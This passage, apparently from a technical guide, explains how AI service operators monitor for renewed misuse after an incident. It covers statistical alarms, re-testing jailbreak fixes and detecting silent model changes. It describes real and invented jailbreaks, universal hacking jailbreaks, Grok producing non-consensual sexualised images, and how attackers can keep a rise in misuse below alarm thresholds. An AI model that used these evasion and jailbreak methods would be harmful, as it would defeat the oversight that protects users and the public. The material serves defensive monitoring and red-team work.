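| 10 | 58 days | 2.6 days |
| 15 | 440 days | 3.6 days |
| 20 | 3,300 days | 4.5 days |
| 25 | 25,000 days | 5.4 days |

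Raising the threshold by five points makes false alarms more than seven times as rare and delays detection by about one day. In general, according to Halme and Koivunen, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the interval between false alarms. They also cite George Moustakides's proof that no other method with the same false-alarm interval has a shorter worst-case delay, provided the observations are independent and their distributions before and after the change are known.

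The operator rarely knows how large the rise will be. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that a low reference value suits small rises but reacts slowly to large ones, and that a high value does the opposite. A patient attacker who adds only four matches a day keeps the average at 24, just below the reference value of 24.7, so the alarm would typically take more than a month. An operator worried about this could run a second CUSUM tuned to a smaller rise, though this would add some false alarms.

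After an incident, the attacker may still be active on the first day of the watch period. JMP's *Statistical Details for Average Run Length* (2021) describes starting the sum above zero, which speeds up detection of a problem that is there from the start and has little effect on false alarms. In the example, starting the sum at 10 instead of 0 brings the alarm forward to day four.

### Why real traffic breaks the calculation

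The figure of 3,300 days holds only if the counts are Poisson and the operator knows their usual mean, and neither is likely in an AI service.

Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, analysed 6.12 billion requests to a commercial AI platform between April 2025 and April 2026. Traffic peaked daily and was higher on weekdays than at weekends. Overall traffic rose until late summer and autumn, then fell. Requests to most models came in bursts, and busy periods tended to follow one another. For one popular model, many users became active at about the same time, possibly because related accounts were splitting traffic to stay under the platform's limits.

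Other studies also found uneven traffic. *ServeGen* (2025) found bursts and strong daily swings, though one model's requests came steadily for a whole day. *FineServe* (2026) needed a negative binomial distribution, which allows a larger variance than the Poisson, to reproduce how many requests arrive within the same few milliseconds. All three studies cover requests in general, mostly over short intervals, so an operator still has to measure how much its own daily matches vary.

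Weekly cycles are the easiest problem to correct. Suppose the invented service's average of 20 consists of 24 matches on each weekday and 10 on each weekend day. A Saturday with 20 matches is double the usual count, but it would look normal on a chart with a single baseline. The operator can use a separate expected count for each day of the week and multiply it by 0.5 / ln(1.5), or 1.23, to get that day's reference value for a 50% rise. This gives 29.6 on weekdays and 12.3 at weekends.

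Clustered counts are a bigger problem. Suppose each trainer whose conversations match the classifier has four matches on the same day, so that an average of five trainers produces the 20 matches. The mean is unchanged, but the variance is four times as large. The fixed limit of 33.4 now gives a false alarm about every 15 days instead of once a year. Statisticians call counts with this extra variance overdispersed.

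Public health agencies have the same problem with cases of disease. *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* describes the solution Farrington and colleagues used in 1996, which was to let the variance be a multiple φ of the mean and estimate φ from past data. In the example φ is 4, so the three-standard-deviation limit rises to 20 + 3 × √80, or about 47. The CUSUM threshold has to rise from 20 to 80 to keep the same minimum false-alarm interval, and the CUSUM then takes more than two weeks to detect a rise to 30. Counting trainers instead of matches would make the counts Poisson again but wouldn't shorten the delay, because five independent events a day contain much less information than 20.

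A product launch can raise the daily count of matches without any new misuse. If active accounts grow from 200,000 to 260,000, the operator should expect 26 matches a day instead of 20. Dividing matches by active accounts corrects for this, as long as the new customers resemble the old ones. If the new customers are students who never ask for training material, the rate falls, and the attacker can add six matches a day before it returns to its earlier level.

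The UK Health Security Agency discovered the opposite error during the COVID-19 epidemic. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes daily alarms for 316 local areas of England, which at first adjusted for the number of people tested. In March 2021 schools began regular testing and the number of tests jumped. When the number fell about a week later, the share of positive tests rose and many more areas got a red rating. The agency stopped adjusting for the number of tests and used case numbers alone. An AI operator could make the same mistake when a free trial ends and thousands of harmless accounts leave. Plotting both the count and the rate helps, because an alarm on only one of them is a reason to check the number of accounts first.

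Days from the incident can distort this baseline, as they can an account's own. Suppose the operator averages the last 28 days, and on seven of them an attack raised the count from 20 matches a day to 60. The average is then 30, exactly the level that should cause an alarm. Simms and colleagues reduced the weight of unusually high days in the baseline and left out the most recent 14 days. Duchemin, Noufaily and Hocine (2023), in *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings*, developed a similar reweighting for sick leave at many companies at once. The operator can leave out the days of the attack, as with a stolen key, but it may also need a new baseline after the fix. If a stricter filter drives some trainers away, the old average is too high and could hide renewed misuse.

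Even a clean baseline may be too short. The average of 28 Poisson counts with a true mean of 21 or 22 can easily be 20. The minimum false-alarm interval for the CUSUM in the example falls from 3,300 days to about 530 if the true mean is 21, and to about 90 if it is 22. Heidema and colleagues simulated charts with estimated baselines and a target of 150 periods between false alarms. The true interval fell short of the target in 40% to 60% of cases, whatever the length of the baseline. They cite a recommendation to collect at least 200 periods, but found that the interval could still be unreliable when counts were small.

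One solution is to raise the threshold enough to allow for uncertainty in the baseline. In a test on chikungunya infections among travellers, a version of this method that also used prior knowledge of the disease detected nine major outbreaks with one false alarm. A simpler option is to design the chart for the highest plausible normal mean, although renewed misuse would then take longer to detect.

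### Watching thousands of series

A single total can hide an attack on one part of the service, so an operator may want to track each combination of country and request type separately. This creates a multiple-testing problem, because false alarms add up across the series. With 50 countries and 40 request types, there are 2,000 series. If each has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm each day, the operator gets five or six false alarms a day on average.

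If the operator made each limit strict enough that even one false alarm among the 2,000 series was unlikely, it would miss many real changes. A common compromise is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. The usual method, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, starts with a p-value for each series. The p-value is the chance of a count at least as high as the one observed if nothing has changed.

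To keep the false discovery rate at 10%, the operator sorts the 2,000 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 10% / 2,000 = 0.00005, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. The operator then finds the last p-value that is below its limit and reports that series and all those before it. If ten series have p-values of 0.0004 or less, the operator can report all ten, because the tenth limit is 0.0005. If only one series had a small p-value, the operator would not report it at 0.0004, because its limit would be 0.00005.

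The method assumes that the series are independent or rise and fall together in certain ways. It also controls the rate only for one day's list, so false alarms accumulate when an operator checks every day. Even if nothing changes in any series, the list will contain false alarms on up to 10% of days, or up to about nine days in a 90-day watch period.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that this difficulty is unavoidable for any alarm with a finite average run length, because such an alarm will eventually go off even if nothing ever changes. In that case, someone who waits for the first alarm and acts on it is acting on a list that is 100% false, even after a wait of 10,000 days. A longer false-alarm interval delays this but doesn't prevent it.

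A proposed measure called "error over patience" divides the error by the expected length of monitoring. An operator who expects to watch for 90 days and accepts a false discovery rate of 10% would set the limit at 0.1 / 90, or 1 in 900 per day. The false discovery rate then stays at or below 10% for any rule the operator uses to decide when to stop, as long as the watch lasts no more than 90 days on average. If nothing changes, the first false alarm comes after at least 900 days on average. In simulations of changes at fixed times, the method that enforces this limit reported more real changes, and sooner, than a CUSUM with thresholds that rose over time. Bayesian methods did well when the changes followed the pattern they assumed in advance.

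Accounts open and close during monitoring, which complicates the bookkeeping for any method that tracks each one. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025) develops procedures for networks whose sensors come and go, much as accounts do.

An operator who only needs to know whether the attack has returned somewhere can combine the evidence from all the series. Halme and Koivunen compared several ways of doing this on 100 simulated series. Methods that discount weak signals detected a change fastest when it affected only one series, while a method that pools small disturbances became more competitive as the change spread. An attacker who works from one country is therefore easiest to find in the separate series, while the total is better for finding one who spreads a few requests over all 50 countries.

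### Alarms that allow for repeated looks

Ordinary statistical tests assume that people decide in advance when to look at the data. In a watch period, people check the figures every morning and stop when they see something worrying. If each daily test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 79%. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends "anytime-valid" methods because their guarantees hold whenever the user decides to stop.

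These methods use e-values, which are never negative and average at most 1 if nothing has changed. An e-value is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bettor can't expect to make a profit, so a large profit is evidence that something has changed.

In the worked example, a suitable payout for each day is the probability of the count under a mean of 30 divided by its probability under a mean of 20. The first day's 22 matches turn one dollar into 34 cents. If the bettor stakes everything again each day, the dollar becomes 88 cents on day two, $11 on day three, $66 on day four and about $1,950 on day five. A theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching c dollars to 1/c if nothing has changed. An operator who accepts a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm can therefore set the alarm at $100, which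 the bettor passes on day five, and can check the total as often as they like.

This bet works badly if the attacker waits. The bet loses 85% of its value on an ordinary day with 20 matches, so after ten such days the dollar is almost gone. Winning it back would take about nine days of attack at the raised level. The operator can solve this by starting a new one-dollar bet every day and adding up the value of all the bets. The total is an example of an e-detector, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo developed in *E-detectors* (2022) for data whose exact distribution is unknown. Setting the alarm at a total of 3,300 dollars guarantees an average of at least 3,300 days between false alarms. In the example, the total reaches about 10,000 dollars on day five.

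The daily bets limit how often false alarms happen, but not the chance of ever raising one. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that limiting that chance often means slower detection. For a watch period of a few months, a long average interval between false alarms is usually enough.

Conformal martingales apply the same betting idea without a formula for the probability of each count. The operator scores each new case for strangeness and compares that score with those of earlier, normal cases. If only two of 99 earlier conversations were at least as strange as the new one, its p-value is about 3%. When nothing has changed, every p-value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so nobody can expect to profit by betting on small ones. A martingale is the record of a fair game, here the bettor's money over time.

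*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the conformal martingale so that it doesn't raise an alarm for every harmless change. It monitors a model whose predictions can later be checked against the right answers. If the mix of inputs changes slightly, WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. It raises an alarm if the relation between inputs and answers changes, or if the inputs become too different from the earlier ones for reweighting to help. In a test on medical spending data, a standard conformal martingale raised an unnecessary alarm after a harmless change in the inputs, but WATCH did not.

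Prinster and colleagues also measured how long it took to detect harmful changes in three datasets. With a 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, WATCH took an average of 116 to 190 observations. An earlier method with the same guarantee, which tracked the model's errors directly, took 537 to 803. When they allowed false alarms an average of 20,000 observations apart, the delay for WATCH fell to between 102 and 156 observations. Standard conformal martingales were about as fast, so the main benefit of WATCH is fewer unnecessary alarms.

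However, WATCH would be a risky choice for counting attacks, because a returning attacker changes the mix of inputs and WATCH is built to adapt to mild changes of this kind. It would be better for detecting whether the classifier has begun to misjudge conversations, with the reviewers' decisions as the correct answers.

A newer method is designed to detect changes that nobody has described in advance. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, by Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), the bettor can revise its guess about the change after each observation. One version uses a language model to propose a description of the difference, such as "the user mentions a staff exercise". The bet wins if the next conversation fits the description better than the average conversation in a set collected before the change.

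Suppose 10% of the earlier conversations mention a staff exercise. A cautious bet of half the money then increases the total by 45% if a new conversation mentions an exercise and reduces it by 5% if it doesn't. On three real datasets, including notes from an AI system that writes up medical appointments, monitors that learned this way were faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level. Thirty earlier examples were enough to control false alarms well. The method could help an operator notice that an attacker has switched from staff training to another pretext, though Zhou and colleagues did not test it on attackers.

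None of these methods corrects for a wrong baseline. The bet in the worked example is fair only if the normal mean is no more than 20. If the mean is 22, each dollar bet becomes $2.70 on average each day even without an attack, and the 1% guarantee no longer holds. Conformal methods avoid the Poisson assumption but typically require that the order of normal cases doesn't matter. Xie considers this hard to justify for deployed language models, because users adapt to earlier answers and the model may change. Prinster and colleagues corrected their theory after publication because it had left out a condition on how new data may depend on the order of past data.

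### When a simple limit is enough

A fixed limit works well when the normal count is close to zero. The invented service has blocked the original phishing template, and almost nobody should be sending it. If an honest user sends it once every 50 days, the operator can investigate every match and will have about seven false alarms a year, so a CUSUM would add nothing.

A simple daily limit also works well for large rises. If the daily average goes from 20 to 60, the count has a more than 99.9% chance of crossing the limit of 33.4 on the first day. An attacker who needs thousands of answers, such as one collecting training data for another model, will usually produce a rise of this size. The CUSUM is worth the extra effort when a rise of 50% or less matters and the normal count is large enough to hide it.

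A small company with only two weeks of data can't reliably estimate weekly cycles or clustering. Until it has a longer record, it may do better with a high alarm limit, such as twice the busiest normal day. Someone should also read a sample of the matches, since what people ask for may change before the number of matches does.

Simms and colleagues used a rule for detecting lasting rises that local health teams could apply without statistical training. An area got a red rating if its cases exceeded the daily limit on at least two of the last 14 days, or were above the expected number on at least 12 of them. If each day is equally likely to be above or below the expected number, and the days are independent, the second condition has a 0.6% chance of being met in any fortnight. An operator could use it with a spreadsheet and a separate expected count for each day of the week.

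## Re-testing the fix

A lack of alerts doesn't prove that a fix works, so the operator also has to attack its own service with the method that succeeded in the incident. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the company reproduces reported jailbreaks, changes its safeguards and tests again. Deciding what else to try, and how many refusals in a row are enough, takes more thought than repeating the original attack.

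### A test set in four parts

The test set starts with the original attack, copied from the logs along with everything else the model received, including earlier messages, attached documents and the system prompt. A prompt that worked as the sixth message of a conversation may fail as the first, and the operator would then credit the fix with a refusal that the old version would also have given. If an isolated copy of the old version still exists, the attack is worth running there first, because if it fails on that copy, something is wrong with the test.

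The next step is to test variants of the attack. For the invented service's phishing template, these could name other companies, use other languages, spread the request over several messages or replace staff training with another pretext, such as a university study. A language model can write hundreds of variants quickly, but they may resemble one another, so a second model or a person should write some too. In the fixed jailbreak test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts came from an attacker model that the company had not used to generate training data.

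A new fix can also undo an earlier one. A new system prompt may leave out a sentence added after last year's incident, and a retrained classifier may get worse at spotting an attack it used to recognise. The set therefore keeps the prompts from earlier incidents, which software engineers call regression testing. OpenAI tests Astra this way against jailbreaks from previous testing periods.

A service that refused every request would pass all of these tests, so the set also needs harmless requests that resemble the attack but should still get an answer, such as a real trainer's request for a sample phishing email with a training notice on it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier for the model Claude Fable 5 flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic trained the classifier after Amazon researchers found a way, in June 2026, to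 make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5's separate biology safeguards had a similar problem. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut the number of biology questions diverted to a less capable model by about 85% in testing, which suggests that most of those diversions had been avoidable.

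For the invented service, a full test might look like this.

| Part | Prompts | Runs of each | Total runs | Condition for passing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Original attack | 10 | 20 | 200 | No usable phishing material |
| Variants | 200 | 5 | 1,000 | No usable phishing material |
| Earlier incidents | 50 | 4 | 200 | No harmful answer |
| Harmless lookalikes | 300 | 1 | 300 | At least 285 answered |

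If the service handles a million exchanges a day, these 1,700 runs add less than 0.2% to its traffic.

### How much a clean run proves

Suppose an attack still works 2% of the time. Even 50 tests have a 36% chance of missing it every time. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the formula for an attack that succeeds with probability p on each of K independent attempts:

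chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.02, the operator needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work once.

The same formula shows how high the attack's true success rate could still be when every run is clean. After 200 clean runs, it could be as high as about 1.5%, because at that rate 200 clean runs in a row would happen 5% of the time. This figure is called the 95% upper bound, and with more than about 50 clean runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates it well. Real attackers can try again, and at a 1.5% success rate, 100 attempts have a 78% chance of at least one success.

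| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that 100 attempts at that rate succeed at least once |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The true rate may be zero, but the operator would need more than 5,800 clean runs to get the last figure below 5%. It can combine runs from different days as long as the service hasn't changed, so 200 clean runs a day for 30 days would be enough. If the model or a safeguard changes, the count restarts from zero.

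A small remaining success rate may be tolerable if the operator also watches for accounts that make repeated attempts. An attacker who succeeds on 1.5% of attempts needs about 67 attempts on average, and nearly all of them end in a refusal that the service can log. The invented service's watch list records any account that sends three near-duplicates of a refused request in a day. The danger is greater if the attacker can spread the attempts over dozens of accounts, or if one harmful answer could do serious damage.

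The same arithmetic applies to published figures. If 1% of attempts got past Fable 5's new classifier, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. However, Anthropic says the information the model may give in these cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, so the success rate alone would overstate the danger.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by sending 50 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B, a small and old model. When the model answered each request once, none of their three graders counted any successes. With 100 answers per request, a grader based on the model Qwen3 counted at least one success for half of the requests. The true share may be lower, because some of the outputs were incoherent or off topic and judging 100 answers gives a grader more chances to make a mistake. The experiment used the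 default temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. Testers sometimes turn the randomness off to make their results repeatable, which would have hidden this weakness.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If the fix is a classifier that reads only the prompt, it will normally give the same text the same score every time, so 200 runs of one prompt test it little more than one run does. Variants test it much better, but their average success rate can be misleading. Suppose 199 of the invented service's 200 variants never work and one works half the time. The average is 0.25%, but an attacker who finds the working variant will keep using it. Running each variant five times gives a 97% chance of exposing it. The operator should therefore report the highest success rate of any variant as well as the average. OpenAI uses a similarly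 strict rule when it tests models against attackers that adapt over several messages. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every one of the attacker's attempts.

### When a fix fits only the test

Engineers will naturally keep adjusting a fix and retrying it on the same test prompts. After enough rounds, it may block those prompts and little else. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed prompt injection attacks with adaptive ones, in which a program revises its instructions based on the results. The defences that did best against the fixed attacks seldom failed against them, but the adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time.

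OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-5.6. It used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. The best one it found completed 10% of a set of hacking tasks in an early round and none after further repairs, though OpenAI claims the 0% success rate only "for this attack". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its own tests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each of these, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. Its testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and immediately see each classifier's verdict, so an ordinary attacker would probably need longer.

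An operator can make this kind of tuning less likely by splitting the variants. The engineers work with one half, and one or two testers keep the other half to themselves. The testers report only how many attacks got through and what sort of harm resulted. If the engineers need to see a hidden prompt to repair something, the testers move it to the open half and write a new one. The testers should also add wordings that reviewers find in live traffic, since those show what attackers are trying now.

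The original attack should stay in the test set no matter how many times it has failed, because a later change to the system could let it work again. OpenAI has retired two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. That makes sense for comparing models, but it would be a mistake with a test meant to detect whether an old weakness has returned.

The set is also a collection of attacks that worked, so it would be very useful to the next attacker. The operator can store it in the restricted incident archive and log who opens it. Managers and customers who want to know whether the fix works rarely need more than the pass and failure counts.

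### Errors by automated graders

Nobody will read 1,400 answers to attack prompts every day, so a program has to decide which attacks succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues found that the choice of program can matter more than the choice of attack. They translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, sent them to three models and translated the answers back into English. A grader that counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success put the attack's success rate at 96.0%. The Qwen3 grader, which also judged how specific and convincing the answers were, put it at 2.7%. Many answers had no refusal phrase because the model had misunderstood the task. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

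Stricter graders can also give different results. For an attack that hides the request inside layers of fiction, a trained classifier measured a success rate of 0%, while the Qwen3 grader measured 37.3%. Without human judgments of the individual answers, we can't tell which rate was more accurate.

For a phishing incident, the operator should count a test attack as successful if the system produces something an attacker could use, such as a login page that captures passwords. A grader that checks only for an apology would mark a response as safe even if it apologized and then included a working page.

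A grader that misses successes also increases the number of runs the operator needs. If it misses one success in five, an attack that works 2% of the time appears to work 1.6% of the time, and the required runs rise from 149 to 186. A grader that wrongly reports 1% of refusals as successes would waste people's time with about 14 false alarms in each full test, and the team might soon stop looking at them.

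People therefore need to check the grader. They can read every answer it counts as a success, because there should be few. Checking the answers it counts as safe is harder. If someone reads 100 of the 1,400 at random and finds no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on the share that are missed successes is still 3%, or about 40 answers. People learn more by mixing in unlabelled harmful answers from the incident's logs and counting how many the grader flags. The harmless requests need a spot check too, since a service can "answer" a trainer with two vague paragraphs and no sample email.

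### When to run the tests

The operator should run the full set whenever it changes the model, the system prompt, a classifier or a tool, ideally both before and after the change reaches customers. Tool changes are easy to overlook. If an assistant that could only draft emails is later allowed to send them, an old attack may do much more damage even though the model is the same. The operator should also run the set on a schedule, perhaps every night, to cover unannounced changes.

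The tests have to run on the version that customers use. The UK AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final ones because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. An operator can cause the same problem in its own tests by using a copy with an old system prompt, or by exempting its test account from a filter. Recording the model and safeguard versions with every result makes such mistakes easier to find.

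Test accounts should get the same treatment as customers' accounts, but the statistical alarms must exclude their traffic, because hundreds of test attacks would far outnumber the hypothetical service's usual 20 matches a day.

OpenAI runs its main jailbreak tests for Astra on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public service. A provider investigating an incident would do well to test both with and without the classifiers. Testing the public service shows what an attacker could get today, and testing the model alone shows how much would get out if a classifier failed. Most organisations that use another company's model can test only the public service.

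Before changing to a new model, an operator can also replay old conversations with it. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol by having it rewrite the last answer in past ChatGPT conversations and labelling the results automatically. The replay predicted that sexual content against OpenAI's rules would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%, with no other significant increase. In a check on the older GPT-5.5, predicted and actual rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2. OpenAI warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour, which would include the phishing in the invented service. A replay could show whether the service's ordinary customers will still get their answers, but the operator would still need the test set to find out whether the attack works.

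### Testing every interface

A fix may protect one product and leave another open. In early January 2026, people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce undressed images of women and children. xAI restricted image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still let people generate pictures without a subscription. Testing only the version on X would have missed this.

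Operators should list every route to the model, including the website, the phone app, the API, older versions of the API and any partner's product, and test each one separately. 200 clean runs on the website are no evidence about an API with a different filter. If the full set is too expensive to run everywhere, they can run the original attack through every route and the variants only through the routes that attackers have used.

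Testers also need to check what happens after a request is blocked. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, the service passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. This arrangement is reasonable because Anthropic was mainly concerned about abilities that only the newer model has. But an operator who wants to keep a particular output from attackers has to grade the answer the user receives, whichever model wrote it.

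### Tests by outsiders

Outside testers did not build the fix and may think of attacks that the operator would not. After Anthropic repaired Fable 5's safeguards, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new versions. Anthropic reports that the researchers found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also started a programme through which independent researchers can submit possible jailbreaks.

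Journalists tested Grok without any such arrangement after X announced new restrictions on 14 January 2026. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. According to the Irish Examiner's reprint, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests.

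Grok's public account on X was producing fewer such images than before, and the announced changes included a block on them in public posts. The re-test shows that people could still get the images from the chatbot, which is what matters to the person in the photograph, but it doesn't show that this block failed. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports a separate analysis of what users had made with Grok in mid-January, which found that most of it depicted nudity or sexual activity.

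The reporters' results also show a problem with counting refusals. Grok failed to produce the requested images 24 times, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In others it gave no answer, showed a generic error or drew somebody else. An overloaded server may cause an error, so it is safer to repeat those runs than to count them as refusals.

Grok's compliance rate fell from 82% to 67% between the two batches, but a drop that size could be due to chance. X and xAI did not tell Reuters whether they had changed anything between the batches. To measure a fix more reliably, an outsider can save the prompts and photographs from the first test and resend them unchanged, several times each.

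## Detecting unannounced changes in the deployed model

The Reuters reporters could not tell whether xAI had changed Grok between their two batches of prompts. Operators can have the same problem with their own services. An intruder may edit the system prompt, a supplier may replace the model, or a fault may send some requests to a misconfigured server. Any of these changes can undo a fix that has passed its tests.

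### Checking the files

An operator that holds its own files can detect any change to them by hashing each file when it approves a version, then comparing that hash with a new one whenever the service starts and every few minutes afterwards. The files to check include the model's weights, the system prompt, the classifier settings, the tool permissions and the documents an assistant searches. This check would reveal a line deleted from the shop assistant's prompt even if no test asked for a stranger's order details.

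An intruder who can edit the prompt may also be able to edit the list of hashes. If the operator signs the list with a secret key kept on another system, anyone with the matching public key can tell whether the list has changed. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, offers a format that puts the hashes of a model's weights, configuration files, tokenizer and datasets under one signature. OpenSSF intends developers to sign a model during training and users to check the signature each time they use the model.

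Prompts need this protection as much as weights do. The Decoder reported that somebody changed Grok's system prompt on 14 May 2025, and the chatbot began giving answers about "white genocide". In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change had bypassed its code review. Comparing the prompt in use with the last reviewed version would expose this kind of change within minutes, unless the person responsible could also switch off the comparison. xAI then began publishing its prompts, but outsiders can't confirm that Grok is using the published version.

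Documents are harder to check because staff legitimately edit them. The operator can match each changed hash with a record of approved edits. If a shop has 4,000 help pages and 61 hashes changed yesterday, but the record shows approved edits to only 60 of those pages, somebody needs to inspect the remaining page.

### When the supplier holds the files

An organisation that reaches a model through an API can hash its own prompts and documents but not the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine model providers. All nine offered versioned model names, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model behind a name was the one tested in the published safety evaluation. Some names are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer model. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten successive releases over nineteen months.

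Customers should therefore request a fixed version where the provider offers one, so they can test a new version before adopting it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic checks that block an update if it fails the tests. But the provider's system prompt, classifiers or routing may still change under the same version name. The hosting company Replicate comes closest to offering an exact check. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a customer can confirm that today's deployment is the one it tested.

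Abraham and Bucknall also found that six of the nine providers had terms that restrict or could discourage benchmarking. A customer planning to run hundreds of test prompts every night should check its contract first.

### Comparing old and new answers

Without access to the files, the operator has to infer changes from the model's answers, which means knowing how much they normally vary.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a two-sample test, a statistical method for judging whether two sets of data come from the same source. The operator sends a fixed set of prompts several times each and saves the answers. Later it sends the same prompts again. The similarity of two answers to a prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. The distance between the old and new sets is then:

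distance = average similarity among old answers + average similarity among new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new answers

Suppose the answers are 50 tokens long. On average, two old answers match at 12 positions, two new answers also match at 12, and an old and a new answer match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the model had not changed, the distance would be close to zero.

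To decide whether a distance of 6 is large, the operator mixes the answers together, randomly relabels them as old or new, and recalculates the distance. The operator repeats this 1,000 times and counts the original distance as a change if it exceeds at least 95% of the shuffled distances. This method, called a permutation test, needs no assumption about how a language model's answers vary.

In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the test used ten answers to each of 25 prompts and had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as storing the weights at lower precision. It was much less likely to detect a slight reduction in precision. In summer 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach a model) serving four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Those models are now old, so the result is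 weak evidence of what the same companies do today.

In one experiment, training a Llama model further on computer code also changed how it continued Wikipedia articles, by enough for the test to detect. An operator may therefore be able to detect a change without knowing which subject it affects. But different answers aren't necessarily worse, and the distance between outputs was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on coding tasks.

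### Cheaper tests

Some APIs return the probabilities of the leading candidates for each token, usually as logarithms. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x", requests one token, and records these numbers. They fluctuate a little because servers process many requests together, so the method uses a permutation test to compare averages over many requests. The method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1 prices, running it hourly would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

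Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. They counted a change only if the measured shift was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so they probably missed smaller ones. They couldn't confirm what had happened. Of four providers they had asked about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned probabilities.

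A newer method needs only the model's text output. At temperature zero, a model should always choose the most probable token, and most prompts do produce the same first token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the answer switches between them. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that the answer is always the same token. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes finding such prompts by trial and error, then sending five of them three times each. If the model hasn't changed, the three answers to any one prompt will match a quarter of the time, but they will match for all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

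One study checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One change matched an entry in the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

These tests don't reveal what changed, and a new type of chip could trigger them as easily as a new model. Because they are cheap, an operator can run them every hour and run the full incident test set when one detects a change. Changes that affect only some requests need a different test. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes one for providers that secretly answer a tenth of requests with another model. The test had at least a 69% chance of detecting this in 13 of 16 settings, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that made no such substitution.

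### A fall in refusals that goes unflagged

After an incident, the operator also needs to know whether the model has become more willing to help attackers. Suppose the invented service sends the same 500 harmful prompts every day. On the first day of the watch period it refuses 490 of them, or 98%. Some days later it refuses 475, or 95%. The usual test divides the fall by its standard error, using the average refusal rate of 96.5%:

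z = (0.98 − 0.95) / √(2 × 0.965 × 0.035 / 500) = 2.6

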